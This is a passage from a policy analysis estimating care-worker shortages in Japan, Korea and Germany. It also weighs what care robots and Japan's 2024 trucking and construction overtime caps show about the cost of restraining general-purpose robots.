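The German total includes hospital nurses, who account for about 100,000 of the roughly 520,000 additional workers needed. Deutscher Pflegetag's *DPT24 Factsheet Pflege* (2024) cites a narrower estimate by the economic research institute RWI that care homes and home care alone will need between 260,000 and 563,000 extra full-time workers by 2040. Demand will keep growing after 2040. In Destatis' *Long-term care projection* (2023), aging alone raises the number of people needing care from 5.0 million in 2021 to 6.8 million in 2055. Prognos' *Pflegelandschaft Deutschland 2045* (2025) projects that the need for staff will grow faster in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg than in Saxony, where a larger share of people already receive care.

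| Projection | Published | End year | Method | Additional workers needed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, health ministry | 2024 | Fiscal 2040 | Need under local care plans minus 2022 headcount | 570,000 |
| Korea, Bank of Korea | 2024 | 2042 | Demand minus forecast supply, including childcare and household help | 610,000 to 1.55 million |
| Korea, KDI | 2026 | 2043 | Extra elder-care workers needed to maintain current service | 990,000 |
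| Germany, Destatis | 2024 | 2049 | Demand minus two supply scenarios, including hospitals | 280,000 to 690,000 |
| Germany, RWI | 2021 | 2040 | Extra full-time workers in care homes and home care | 260,000 to 563,000 |
| China | – | – | No verified projection for comparison | – |

These numbers cannot be added up or ranked precisely, because they cover different jobs and years. They were also made at different times. KDI's is new, but the nursing council was still citing the 2024 German projection in September 2025, and Japan's Digital Agency was still using the 570,000 figure in April 2026. The Japanese ministry has issued an estimate at the start of each three-year planning period, so the next is probably due in 2027.

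China's row is blank because this report lacks a verified figure, though official or scholarly estimates may well exist. Any estimate will depend heavily on the assumed staffing ratio, so a shortfall quoted without that ratio is hard to interpret. For every 10 million people who need care, one carer per five people means 2 million workers, and one per four means 2.5 million.

### How small changes move the gap

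Japan's projected need for care workers in 2040 is almost five times its projected shortage, so if supply stays the same, each 1 percent change in need changes the shortage by nearly 5 percent.

If each person in care had 10 percent fewer staff, Japan would need 2.45 million care workers instead of 2.72 million. With supply unchanged at 2.15 million, the gap would shrink by almost half. Healthier aging could also reduce the need. If the share of people aged 85 and over in Kumamoto who need care fell by a tenth, from 60.1 percent to 54.1 percent, the prefecture would have 6,805 fewer cases out of 109,730, or 6.2 percent. The same percentage cut in the national need for staff would lower it to 2.55 million. The effect in 2040 would probably be larger, since more of those in care will be over 85.

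| Assumption for Japan in 2040 | Workers needed | Gap with supply at 2.15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry's estimate | 2.72 million | 570,000 |
| 10 percent more staff per person in care | 2.99 million | 840,000 |
| 10 percent fewer staff per person in care | 2.45 million | 300,000 |
| Healthier aging at 85 and over | 2.55 million | 400,000 |
| Healthier aging and 10 percent fewer staff | 2.30 million | 150,000 |

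If the supply of care workers were 100,000 lower than the 2021 forecast implies, every gap in the table would grow by 100,000.

A 10 percent cut in staff per person could come from general-purpose robots, single-task machines, better-run shifts, or giving people less care. Japan's ratio of care workers to people certified as needing care fell by 4.5 percent, nearly half that amount, between fiscal 2022 and 2024. Such a fall would count as a gain that restraint would forfeit only if robots let the remaining staff provide the same care.

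## What robots have changed in Japanese nursing homes

Nearly all the robots now used in Japanese nursing homes perform a single task, and the most common kind is a monitoring sensor placed under a mattress or on a wall. Restraining general-purpose robots would not affect these machines, but their record helps show what would be lost, because it indicates how much of the carer shortage simpler machines can cover. It is also the only large body of measurements from real nursing homes.

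### Devices in use

The Japanese government says a robot must sense, decide and act, and its list of care robots includes bed sensors. In a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent had at least one robot (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, *Robots and labor in the service sector*, 2026). In a 2025 health ministry survey of 2,565 residential facilities of several types, 47 percent had sensors or cameras to monitor residents.

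| Device | What it does | Homes with it, 2017 | Facilities with it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors and cameras | Alert staff when a resident gets up or falls | 14.9% | 47.2% |
| Lifting aids | Move a resident from bed to wheelchair, or support the carer's back | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Bathing aids | Help residents in and out of the bath | 2.9% | 26.2% |
| Walking aids | Steady residents indoors or outdoors | About 1% | 4.4% |
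| Toileting aids | Predict need, or help on the toilet | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Social robots | Talk, sing or respond to touch | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The two surveys cover different mixes of homes, and the jump in bathing aids may partly reflect a wider definition. Social robots have barely spread in eight years. Few devices of any kind have reached home care, and only 3.1 percent of home-visit services have monitoring equipment.

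### How sensors change a night shift

In a health ministry report on a round of trials, published in March 2026, a private nursing home in Tochigi Prefecture described how cameras had changed its night checks. Staff used to look into each of 45 rooms every two or three hours, and some residents noticed them coming, got up and fell. Staff can now check a screen instead. With the existing AI cameras, they often learned of a fall only after it had happened, so the home planned to add a newer type that sends an alert when someone starts to get out of bed, leaves the room or makes an unusual noise.

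Sensors reduce patrols. In trials that MHLW published in 2025, scheduled visits fell from 7.3 to 4.0 per resident between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. Staff used some of the time saved for other visits, and checks of diapers and pads rose from 0.5 to 0.8 per resident.

The time saved is small. Japan's health ministry found that sensors cut the time spent on patrols and direct care by an average of 17 minutes per night worker across 38 facilities, less than 3 percent of a ten-hour shift. In 30 percent of 152 facilities that took part in trials between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the ministry found that this time stayed the same or rose.

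The ministry also made a much more favorable estimate, that one night worker could look after about 1.3 times as many residents with a sensor at every bed. This is an average of only eight nursing homes, and it depends heavily on the three that took part in fiscal 2023, which averaged 1.61. The five that took part in fiscal 2024 averaged 1.06, and in one of them the number of residents a worker could look after fell by a quarter. In six of the eight homes, a second worker stood by to help when calls overlapped. The calculation includes the time that worker spent helping but not the time spent waiting.

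### Whether homes with robots have more staff

The minutes robots save on a shift might matter less than whether they help keep carers in the job. Comparing homes with and without robots is a poor way to find out, since a home may buy robots because it cannot hire. Eggleston and her colleagues therefore looked for differences in robot use unrelated to a home's own staffing.

They found them in subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures began paying part of the price of care robots, usually half, up to ¥100,000 each. By 2017 their plans ranged from no subsidized robots to more than one per nursing home. The method treats those plans as a natural experiment and has two steps:

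1. Estimate how much the subsidies raised robot use. One more planned robot per home went with a 43-point rise in the chance that a home had any.
2. Divide the difference in staffing that went with the subsidies by that rise. The published estimates imply about 12 percent more care workers per planned robot, and 12 divided by 0.43 is 28.

Adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 percent. The number of nurses rose by 39 percent and total staff by about 26 percent.

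| Staff | Simple comparison | Natural experiment | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28% | +13% to +42% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% | +14% to +63% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% | +5% to +46% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% | −32% to +16% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% | +106% | +73% to +139% |

These percentages are approximate because, like the study, they treat differences in logarithms as percentages. The intervals come from the study's standard errors. Converted exactly, the three headline gains would be 32, 47 and 29 percent.

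All the growth was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them non-regular, so doubling the non-regular staff is enough to produce the 28 percent increase.

The method fails if subsidies hardly affect robot use. Researchers test for this with an F-statistic and usually want at least 10. The study reports 73. The coefficient and standard error in its adoption table imply only about 23, perhaps because the controls or error calculations differ, but both figures are comfortably above 10.

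Eggleston and colleagues also assume that subsidies affected staffing only through robots, which is harder to check. A prefecture that subsidized robots might also have helped its nursing homes in other ways. The researchers control for whether it subsidized recruitment or better buildings, and they find similar labor markets in prefectures with and without robot subsidies. These checks make the assumption reasonable, but they can't rule out every other kind of help a prefecture might have given.

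In simple comparisons, staffing is only 3 to 8 percent higher in homes with robots. According to the study, this is because homes with the worst hiring problems were the most likely to buy robots, which would hide much of the benefit. This is plausible, but it is easier to believe that robots increased staffing than that they increased it by as much as the larger estimate. That estimate describes only homes that bought robots because of a subsidy, and they may have had more to gain than most. The effect is also large for devices that each attracted at most ¥100,000 of subsidy.

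Adopting robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to call retention a problem, with an interval from 2 to 50 points. The study compared staffing levels in a single year, because the survey cannot track the same home from one year to the next. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* incorrectly says the study compared staffing trends.

### A smaller estimate from later surveys

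Three of the same researchers did follow individual homes, surveying them in early 2020 and 2022. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found that staffing and retention rose along with robot use, most clearly for monitoring devices and non-regular carers. The increases were modest. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that a 10 percent increase in robots was associated with a 0.24 percent increase in staff. Doubling a home's monitoring devices, from an average of 7.7, was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses.

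These are correlations, and good management might explain both why a home buys sensors and why it keeps its staff. The two studies also measure different things, and a first robot may change a home more than a tenth one does. The smaller figure is still relevant to planning for 2040, because many homes already have their first robot.

Residents seem to have benefited on the whole. Homes with more robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bed sores. Falls were more common in homes that used mobility robots, possibly because frail residents tried to do more on their own.

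### Why this does not show a smaller national shortage

A home that attracts twelve part-time carers may have taken them from other homes, which would leave the overall shortage unchanged. Better retention suggests that robots keep some people in care work who would have left, but neither study traces where workers came from or where they would otherwise have gone.

More employees do not necessarily mean more hours of care if many work part-time. The 2017 survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and her colleagues say that robots may have had no net effect on the number of full-time-equivalent staff.

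The staffing gains in individual homes have not shown up as growth in Japan's care workforce. The share of residential facilities with monitoring devices rose from 30 percent in fiscal 2022 to 47 percent in fiscal 2025. As a rough estimate, if half of Japan's carers work in residential facilities and each newly equipped facility gained 28 percent more carers, the country would have gained about 50,000 care workers. Instead, the workforce fell in fiscal 2023 and stayed flat the year after. It might have fallen further without the devices, and other industries were offering better pay.

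### Robots that made extra work

The anthropologist James Wright saw care robots fail during his fieldwork for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He studied a publicly funded nursing home, which he calls Sakura, while it tried three robots. Hug was a lifting machine, Paro a furry robotic seal that responds to touch, and Pepper a small humanoid that led recreation sessions.

All three robots needed looking after. Pepper and Paro did little for residents unless a member of staff joined in, so they added to the staff's workload without replacing any of their tasks. These two robots also took over some of the work that carers found most rewarding and left the carers with the chores. The director concluded that none of the robots saved enough labor, and the home sent them back. Most of the staff complained of back pain, but low wages seemed to be the bigger obstacle to hiring.

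Wright's findings fit the later surveys better than they first appear to, because he studied lifting and social robots, while the staffing gains in those surveys were greatest for sensors, which need less attention. Lifting aids can save time when carers do use them. According to the health ministry, a device that lets one carer do a transfer that used to take two saves nine minutes of work per toilet visit.

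Wright also suggests a less welcome use for robots. When a robot leads the singing or chats with residents, it matters less how well carers know Japanese and local customs. That could help homes employ migrants, but it would also mean treating care as less skilled work. So far robots do not seem to have had much effect on migration. Eggleston and her colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign staff, but the link disappeared when they used the subsidies to isolate the robots' effect.

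### Relaxed staffing rules

If robots save labor, homes should be able to run with fewer staff, and the government has begun to let them. Nursing homes must normally have one care worker or nurse for every three residents. In 2021 the government eased the separate night-time minimum for nursing homes that put a sensor at every bed and give staff headsets or similar equipment (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *第211回社会保障審議会介護給付費分科会（持ち回り開催）の概要について*, 2022). A cabinet plan of June 2022, quoted in a health ministry paper, ordered trials of staffing below the normal ratio. In 2024 the government let private care homes employ 0.9 workers per three residents.

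For a home with 60 residents, the 2024 rule lowers minimum staffing from 20 full-time equivalents to 18. To qualify, the home must use several technologies, divide tasks among its staff, and try the new system for at least three months at normal staffing. It must also show with data that care has not suffered and that staff are under less strain.

The health ministry tested this ratio in twelve private homes in 2025 and early 2026. The homes moved some carers to cleaning, serving meals and other indirect work, then left those hours out of the ratio. Only two got past three residents per worker, reaching 3.34 and 3.36. Several ended the trial with more staff per resident than at the start. Three homes were preparing to apply for the lower minimum.

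One of the two homes with the leanest staffing cut overtime by 100 to 200 hours a month. The other saved an hour and a half a day on giving out medicines and reported far fewer accidents. But a home in Kawasaki that cut its night staff from two to one had more falls. Residents felt sorry for the remaining carer and got up without ringing for help. At a home in Hyogo, a resident stood up from a wheelchair while only one carer was covering the floor, and the home has since gone back to its old system.

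Group homes for people with dementia found it even harder to manage with fewer staff. In trials that MHLW published in 2025, eight homes tried to cover two units at night with the equivalent of 1.6 workers instead of two, and only one succeeded. In the other seven, residents' health declined and they needed more of the staff's time. Even the successful home worried about what would happen if several residents woke at once.

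Most nursing homes also employ more people than the law requires. Public homes average about 2.0 residents per full-time worker and private ones about 2.6. Lowering the legal minimum therefore frees workers only in homes that are close to it.

### Care humanoids

AIREC is the best-known Japanese attempt at a general-purpose care robot. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo are developing the 150-kilogram humanoid with government funding. In a demonstration for Reuters in February 2025, it rolled a man onto his side, as carers do to change diapers and prevent bed sores. It can also fold laundry and help someone sit up or put on socks. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, told Reuters that AIREC should be ready for care facilities around 2030 and cost at least ¥10 million.

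That is a developer's target. A single demonstration with a cooperative volunteer is weak evidence of how the robot would handle a frail person who is confused, in pain or pulling away. Even light work still has far to go, as the D1 robot showed when it failed to pour a drink in September 2026. A robot heavy and strong enough to turn a patient can do more harm than one that pours drinks, so it will need longer testing.

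Japan may end up buying its care humanoids from abroad. Asia Times reports that China is expanding the market with cheaper, mass-produced models. If Japan buys those models, Chinese export limits could deprive its nursing homes of robots even if Japan itself imposed no restraint.

### What residents and carers want

Nursing staff are fairly open to robots that lift people or do indirect care work, but warier of robots that bathe, feed or comfort residents, according to research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues. Family carers surveyed in Hungary similarly wanted robots to help with movement, daily chores and emergency calls, but were hesitant about using them for feeding and personal care.

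AIREC is intended to do both heavy work, such as turning a resident in bed, and intimate work, such as changing a diaper. Carers would gladly share the heavy work. Some residents might prefer a machine to change their diapers because it would be less embarrassing, but others might find that degrading. There is much less evidence from residents than from staff.

Managers seem to see more benefit from monitoring devices than the workers who use them do, although surveys of the two groups did not ask identical questions. When Eggleston and her colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 72 percent said the devices relieved workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used the devices, 42 percent said so. Even so, 46 of the 52 staff in the trials that MHLW published in 2025 wanted to keep their sensors.

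In the same trials, staff rated the well-being of 126 residents on a 25-point scale. The share scoring 14 or more fell from 65 percent before the sensors to 48 percent two or three months after. There was no comparison group, and some decline is normal in people this old and ill, but the figures are no evidence that the time saved made residents happier.

Small services can matter a great deal to residents. In the 2025–26 trials, a home in Kobe changed how it served tea and snacks, and residents complained that they were getting less. Bringing tea is one of the first tasks a general-purpose robot could take over, but for a resident it may be one of the day's few conversations. Members of the government's advisory council on care fees have raised a related worry, and one told the health ministry that talk of "productivity" in care made it sound as if residents were things.

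### How much of the 2040 gap robots could fill

The Japanese government aims to save 20 percent of working hours in care by 2040 through technology and better organization. That would equal the work of 544,000 of the 2.72 million care workers the country is projected to need, almost the whole projected gap of 570,000. The savings measured so far are much smaller.

Single-task devices are the easier case to estimate. Besides the 17 minutes per night shift from sensors and the nine minutes per transfer from lifting aids, the ministry has measured savings of six minutes per shift from record-keeping software and three from toileting sensors. Assume that:

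- half of the care workers needed in 2040 work in residential facilities;
- one shift in five is at night;
- a lifting aid spares each worker one two-person transfer per shift;
- every facility that still lacks these devices gets them.

The average saving is then about 15 minutes in an eight-hour shift, or 3.1 percent. This equals the work of 42,000 workers, or 7 percent of the gap. The number of transfers is the weakest assumption, and each extra transfer per shift would add about 4 percentage points.

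No comparable measurements exist for general-purpose robots, but the trials of the 0.9 ratio give some indication of how much time they might save. In the two homes that separated out the most indirect work, that work took about 12 percent of staff time. A reliable fetch-and-carry robot might take over most of it. A robot that could also turn and lift residents and help them use the toilet might save 30 percent of staff time, though that figure is a guess.

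| Scenario for 2040 | Staff time saved where used | Residential facilities using it | Equivalent workers | Share of 570,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task devices, beyond today's use | 3.1% | All | 42,000 | 7% |
| Fetch-and-carry robots, slow spread | 12% | 10% | 16,000 | 3% |
| Fetch-and-carry robots, fast spread | 12% | 50% | 82,000 | 14% |
| Robots that also give physical care | 30% | 50% | 204,000 | 36% |

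The rows overlap, because a robot that lifts residents would replace some lifting aids. None of the rows includes home care, where a robot would have to handle stairs, clutter and a different layout in every home. If robots could also do home care, the last figure might double.

These estimates also assume that homes use the time saved to employ fewer staff. Many would instead use it to cut overtime or improve care, as the ministry encourages. Residents and carers would still gain, but the number of vacancies would hardly change.

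If Sugano's date is right, nursing homes would lose little direct help from humanoids under a restraint that ended before 2030, although it might slow the robots' development. Under a restraint that lasted through 2040, the homes could lose the equivalent of 16,000 to 204,000 workers in that year, before subtracting what lifting aids and other substitutes could do. The range is wide mainly because it depends on whether robots learn to handle people's bodies safely, which no trial in a working nursing home has yet measured.

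## Japan's 2024 overtime caps in trucking and construction

There is no direct evidence of what care homes would lose by giving up general-purpose robots, because none has had them. Trucking and construction in Japan offer a rough test of how an aging economy copes when labor becomes scarcer and no robot replaces it. In April 2024 Japan capped overtime for truck drivers and construction workers. A widely quoted forecast was that trucks would be unable to carry one-seventh of freight tonnage that year. Goods kept moving, partly because the forecast had greatly overstated the shortfall.

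### What the caps allow

The legal working week in Japan is 40 hours, or 2,080 hours a year. Employers can ask for more only under a written agreement with their staff, and the limits on overtime rise in temporary special circumstances.

| Limit on overtime | Ordinary agreement | Builders, special circumstances | Drivers, special circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one month | 45 hours | Under 100 hours | None |
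| Average over two to six months | None | 80 hours | None |
| In a year | 360 hours | 720 hours | 960 hours |

Construction has the same overtime limits as most other industries. The law exempts disaster recovery and reconstruction from the 100-hour and 80-hour limits, but the yearly limit of 720 hours still applies. An employer who breaks the rules risks six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000.

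A separate standard governs drivers' time on duty, which includes breaks and waiting. Since April 2024 the normal maximum has been 3,300 hours a year, down from 3,516, though an agreement with staff can raise it to 3,400. A day's duty should not exceed 13 hours and cannot exceed 15, except on some long-distance runs. Between shifts, employers must try to give drivers 11 hours of rest and must normally give at least nine, up from eight.

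Parliament passed the overtime caps in 2018. They took effect for large companies in April 2019 and for smaller ones a year later, but drivers, builders, doctors and some sugar makers had until April 2024. In trucking and construction, long hours came partly from customs that no employer could change alone. Drivers waited unpaid at customers' warehouses, and builders worked to deadlines that clients set.

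The caps affected a minority of workers. In a 2022 government survey, 12.6 percent of transport workers worked more than 3,040 hours a year, the most a driver can now work. In construction, 8.5 percent exceeded the new maximum of 2,800 hours. These figures come from *中部圏の運輸業における「2024年問題」* (2024), by the Chubu Region Institute for Social and Economic Research (CRISER), a think tank.

### The forecast of a 14 percent shortfall

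The forecast came from the logistics consultancy NX, which presented *「物流の2024年問題」の影響について（２）* (2022) to a government panel. NX estimated how much freight the new limit on duty time would leave behind:

1. In 2019, 26.6 percent of Japan's 860,000 truck drivers were on duty for more than 3,300 hours. Together they exceeded that limit by 35.5 million hours a year.
2. NX divided those hours by 250 working days, got 141,908, and treated the result as the number of extra drivers needed.
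3. That number is 14.2 percent of all the drivers Japan would then need. Applied to the 2.84 billion tonnes that trucks carried in 2019, it implies a shortfall of 0.4 billion tonnes.

The second step looks like a mistake, because dividing yearly hours by working days gives hours per day, not a number of drivers. If each extra driver were on duty for 3,300 hours a year, 10,750 of them would be enough, and the shortfall would be 1.2 percent.

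Another calculation in the same slides points to the error. NX shows that cutting waiting and loading time by an average of ten minutes per driver per day would eliminate the whole excess. At the time, an average trip kept a driver on duty for more than 11 hours.

Nothing in the calculation supports a loss of 14 percent, but the true loss could still have been larger than 1.2 percent because NX left out the daily limits and rest periods. A driver who has to stop an hour short of the destination may be delayed overnight.

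CRISER made a better estimate two months before the caps began. It added up the hours that each transport worker put in above 3,040 a year and got 193 million. Covering those hours would take about 93,000 people working 2,080 hours each, or 2.7 percent of the transport workforce. The total includes non-drivers, who face different limits.

NX forecast that 34.1 percent of freight would go uncarried in 2030. It added the 0.4 billion tonnes to another 0.54 billion that would go uncarried as drivers retired. Correcting the 0.4 billion figure lowers the forecast to about 21 percent, which is still a serious shortage, and nearly all of it comes from aging.

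In *2030年度に想定される輸送力不足への対応方針*, the transport ministry credits government and industry measures with largely overcoming the 14 percent gap, though it notes that demand also fell by about 12 percent. It now expects a shortfall of 7 percent in 2030 on average assumptions and 25 percent in the worst case. These figures come from Misui (2026), *トラック輸送における労働需給ギャップの将来推計*, which extends the projection to 2050.

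| Forecast | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NX, 2022 | 14% of freight | 34% | – | – |
| NX, with step 2 corrected | 1% | 21% | – | – |
| CRISER, 2024 | 2.7% of labor | – | – | – |
| Misui, 2026, central case | Assumed to be zero | 7% | 25% | 42% |

Misui expects the number of drivers to fall from 880,000 in 2024 to 813,000 in 2030 and 451,000 in 2050, not counting foreign drivers whom Japan might admit. His projection extends the change in each age group between 2020 and 2024, so it depends heavily on two years of a survey that seems unreliable. The survey's count of drivers rose from 920,000 in 2022 to 1.04 million in 2023, then fell to 880,000 in 2024. The retirement of a large cohort is much more certain than the size of the shortage it will cause.

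### What happened after April 2024

Trucks carried slightly more freight in the first year of the caps than in the year before. Hojo (2025), of the Japan Institute of Logistics Systems, an industry association, reports in *2024年度の自動車貨物輸送はどうなったのか* that volumes fell from 2.83 billion tonnes in fiscal 2019 to 2.53 billion in 2020, when the pandemic began, and have stayed near 2.5 billion since. The drop in demand that helped Japan through 2024 therefore happened in 2020.

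Falling freight volume also helped less than the tonnage suggests. Tsuchiya (2023), in *迫りくるトラック運転手不足に対する戦略的政策提言*, points out that the long decline in tonnage has been mainly in sand, gravel and other building materials. Trucks carry these in bulk over short distances, so each driver moves many tonnes. Consumer goods require more drivers per tonne, and their volume had been rising slightly before the pandemic.

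Labor in the whole transport industry, measured as employees times hours, fell by 2.7 percent in fiscal 2024. CRISER had forecast exactly that drop, but the match was partly luck. Its follow-up, *「2024年問題」その後の現在地* (2026), shows labor falling by 7.1 percent in Ishikawa Prefecture and rising by 10.1 percent in neighboring Fukui. The number of transport workers had also been shrinking since 2022, so the caps did not cause the whole drop. Labor fell by another 1.6 percent in fiscal 2025 through September. Output per hour had been growing by about 2.9 percent a year, enough to offset losses of that size.

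Average annual hours for full-time transport employees hardly changed, from 2,130 in 2022 to 2,134 in 2024, though the caps did not apply in the first three months of 2024. According to the farm ministry's *物流に関する政策の動向* (2026), drivers of heavy trucks worked 2,484 hours in 2024 and other truck drivers worked 2,424, compared with 2,052 across all occupations. Heavy-truck drivers earned ¥4.92 million and other truck drivers earned ¥4.37 million, compared with an average of ¥5.27 million. Their hourly earnings were therefore 23 and 30 percent lower than the average worker's.

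Pay in the transport industry rose by 6.5 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to CRISER. Consumer prices rose by about 6 percent over the same period, so the average transport worker gained almost nothing in real terms. Transport pay rose by 18.8 percent in Tokyo but fell by 7 percent in Mie Prefecture. Drivers who had relied on overtime could lose income even if their hourly pay rose.

In March 2025 the prime minister said that the feared breakdown in logistics had not occurred. In the first JILS survey, *物流2024年問題の影響と現状に係る実態調査* (2025), manufacturers and retailers could generally still get their goods moved. However, about half the logistics companies named routes between regions where this had become difficult or impossible, and December 2024 was the worst month.

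A year later, JILS (2026) found that companies were still moving their goods but more often had to hire trucks at short notice, allow more time for delivery or pass work to subcontractors. Tonnage figures do not measure these difficulties. Both surveys drew on people in contact with JILS, whose members were better prepared than other firms, so the results may understate the problems of small businesses.

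Early in 2026, NX interviewed five trucking companies and two of their customers in Saitama Prefecture, near Tokyo. Customers had become more willing to discuss higher rates, and wages were rising. But some small subcontractors were leaving the trade or running fewer trucks, sales were down, and hiring was still difficult. Seven interviews are too few to establish a national trend in freight rates or closures.

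### How companies adjusted

Fuller trucks made the biggest measured difference. The load factor is the tonne-kilometers of freight that trucks carry as a percentage of what they could carry if they drove every kilometer full. Hojo finds that it rose from 37.8 percent in fiscal 2019 to 41.3 percent in April to October 2024. He estimates that this added capacity for about 0.25 billion tonnes, several times the shortfall in the corrected forecast. About two-thirds of the rise came before the caps, when companies were preparing for them but also had other reasons to save money.

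Tsuchiya modeled how far each of several changes could reduce the number of drivers needed, starting from a workforce of 860,000. The transport ministry has published planned gains for 2030, measured against the freight carried in 2024.

| Adjustment | Change measured so far | Tsuchiya's modeled saving | Ministry's planned gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and pooled loads | Load factor up 3.5 points since 2019 | 86,000 drivers | 6.6% |
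| Less waiting and loading | About half of firms surveyed in 2026 see no change | 13,000 | 7.5% |
| Rail, ships and aircraft | Rising on long routes before the caps | 9,000 | 6.4% |
| Relay driving | No national figure | 19,000 | Not listed separately |
| Fewer repeat parcel deliveries | From 11% of parcels in late 2023 to 8.3% in late 2025 | – | Part of a further 5.2% |

The modeled savings are based on changes of different sizes, so they indicate what each measure might contribute but can't be used to rank the measures. The drop in repeat deliveries is approximate because the two parcel surveys may not have covered the same carriers.

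Pooling puts several companies' goods on the same truck. Tsuchiya's estimate assumes that customers accept 10 percent fewer but larger deliveries, which would force some to hold more stock. In relay driving, a driver from Tokyo might meet one from Osaka halfway, swap trailers and go home. The handover takes about half an hour and spares both drivers a rest period on the road. This helps only on long routes, so the saving is modest.

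Pallets let a forklift move boxes that a driver would otherwise carry by hand, but they take up space and reduce a truck's load by 20 to 30 percent. Tsuchiya therefore recommends them mainly for short routes, where a truck can use the time saved to make another trip.

The ministry expects the largest gain from shorter waits, but companies report the least progress there. On trips with a wait, drivers used to spend about three hours waiting and loading. The government wants waiting and loading to take no more than two hours in total on half of all trips by fiscal 2028. Customers can book unloading times and order earlier, but carriers told NX that sales departments resisted earlier order deadlines.

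Rail and ferries had already taken freight from trucks on the longest routes. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of general cargo moving from the Tokyo region to Kyushu by means other than truck rose from about 26 to 48 percent. But *鉄道・海運等の労働需給ギャップの将来推計や新モーダルシフトの効果分析* (Hyodo, 2026) projects that container rail would be 22 to 23 percent short of labor in 2030 if it took on the planned freight without becoming more productive.

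Higher pay is the remaining option. Tsuchiya estimates that attracting 10 percent more people to trucking takes a pay rise of about 14 percent, or more if other industries are also raising wages. That helps explain why the number of transport workers kept falling despite a 6.5 percent rise. Whether low pay is the real cause of such shortages is a wider question, but drivers still earned well below the average after the caps began.

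Taxpayers are paying for part of the adjustment. The ministry has requested ¥20.9 billion for logistics reform in fiscal 2027, more than twice the previous year's funding, according to the trade publisher Kaiji Press (2026). The money would support measures such as pooled deliveries and relay driving.

### Building sites

Full-time construction employees worked 1,993 hours in 2024, 28 fewer than in 2022. That 1.4 percent drop is too small to explain much by itself, though it could matter in trades where everyone else has to wait for a few specialists.

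A builder has fewer ways to adjust than a trucking company. It cannot combine projects the way a trucking company combines partial loads, and an electrician cannot start until the walls are up. Scarcer labor is therefore likely to delay completion and raise prices. The best-known example in Tokyo is the redevelopment of Nakano Sunplaza, a concert hall and hotel. Its estimated cost rose by about ¥90 billion in 2024, and the project stalled. Materials had also become more expensive, so the caps explain at most part of that increase.

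### Driverless trucks and automated bulldozers

Automation did little to help Japan cope with the first years of the caps. Government roadmaps that Tsuchiya reviewed in 2023 had scheduled truck convoys between Tokyo and Osaka from fiscal 2022, with a driver in only the lead truck, and fully driverless trucks on expressways from fiscal 2025. In March 2023 both were still in development and trials.

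In July 2025 the startup T2 began carrying customers' freight between the Tokyo and Osaka areas in trucks that steer themselves on expressways. Each truck still had a driver on board, so the service did not reduce the number of drivers needed. T2 aimed to remove the drivers in fiscal 2027. The ministry's list of gains for 2030 includes delivery drones but not driverless trucks. Misui treats automation as one of several things that might raise productivity and does not estimate its effect separately.

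Automation is more advanced at one construction site, the Naruse dam in Akita Prefecture, where the contractor Kajima has used driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers since 2020. A few people in a control room supervise more than a dozen machines. That ratio exaggerates the labor saved, because it leaves out the people who plan, maintain and repair the system. A dam is also unusually easy to automate, since the machines spread and compact similar layers for months on a closed site. Building an apartment block involves hundreds of different tasks in cramped rooms, often beside other workers. Machines that a person steers remotely are a different way to save labor.

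Driverless trucks and automated rollers are single-task machines, so a rule aimed at general-purpose robots would not cover them, although a broad or carelessly written one might.

### How far the test carries over to restraint

The caps show that an economy can lose 2 or 3 percent of the labor in an essential industry without a visible breakdown, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of losing 25 percent. Trucking started with a lot of slack, since trucks were running at well under half their capacity. Companies also had five years' notice, and demand was lower after the pandemic.

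Companies can carry more freight by filling the empty space in their trucks, but only until the trucks are full. Hojo calculates that fuller trucks alone would cover NX's predicted shortfall for 2030 only if the load factor reached 61 percent, which he considers unrealistic at present. Even with NX's error corrected, covering the gap left by retiring drivers this way would require a load factor well above today's.

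The caps also cut the hours of people who stayed in their jobs, whereas aging shrinks the workforce year after year. Misui tests a case in which the government meets its target for waiting and loading times and each hour of driving moves 13 percent more freight. There would then be spare capacity in 2030, but the shortfall would return at 8 percent in 2040 and reach 28 percent in 2050. Given the number of drivers he projects, those shortfalls equal about 54,000 and 177,000 drivers.

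Driverless trucks could fill much of that gap if they work, and restraining general-purpose robots need not stop them. General-purpose robots would be more useful at the loading dock. In the trips that NX used, loading and unloading took 1 hour 29 minutes of an average 11 hours 6 minutes on duty. If robots did all of that work, each driver could make about 15 percent more trips, equivalent to adding 70,000 drivers in 2050. Pallets and forklifts could save some of that time without robots, so the loss from restraint would be smaller. But driverless trucks would add to the need for robots at the dock, because they would arrive with no driver to unload them.

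General-purpose robots have fewer substitutes on building sites. Single-task machines can compact a dam, but a contractor would need a different one for each job inside an apartment block. Construction could therefore lose the most per missing worker from a long restraint, and the safety case for restraint is also strongest there.

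## Aging farmers, migrant pickers and harvest robots in Japan and Europe

Farming has been losing workers for longer than trucking or construction, so it offers a longer record of how an industry copes. Between 1995 and 2020, the number of people in Japan whose main work was on their family's own farm fell by 47 percent, while inflation-adjusted farm output fell by only 11 percent (Koibuchi and Yamanaka, 2026, *農業人口減少下における日本農業の構造変化と大規模化*). Rice growers adapted by using machines and enlarging their farms. Fruit growers have found both much harder, and they probably have the most to gain from robots.

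### Japan's farmers

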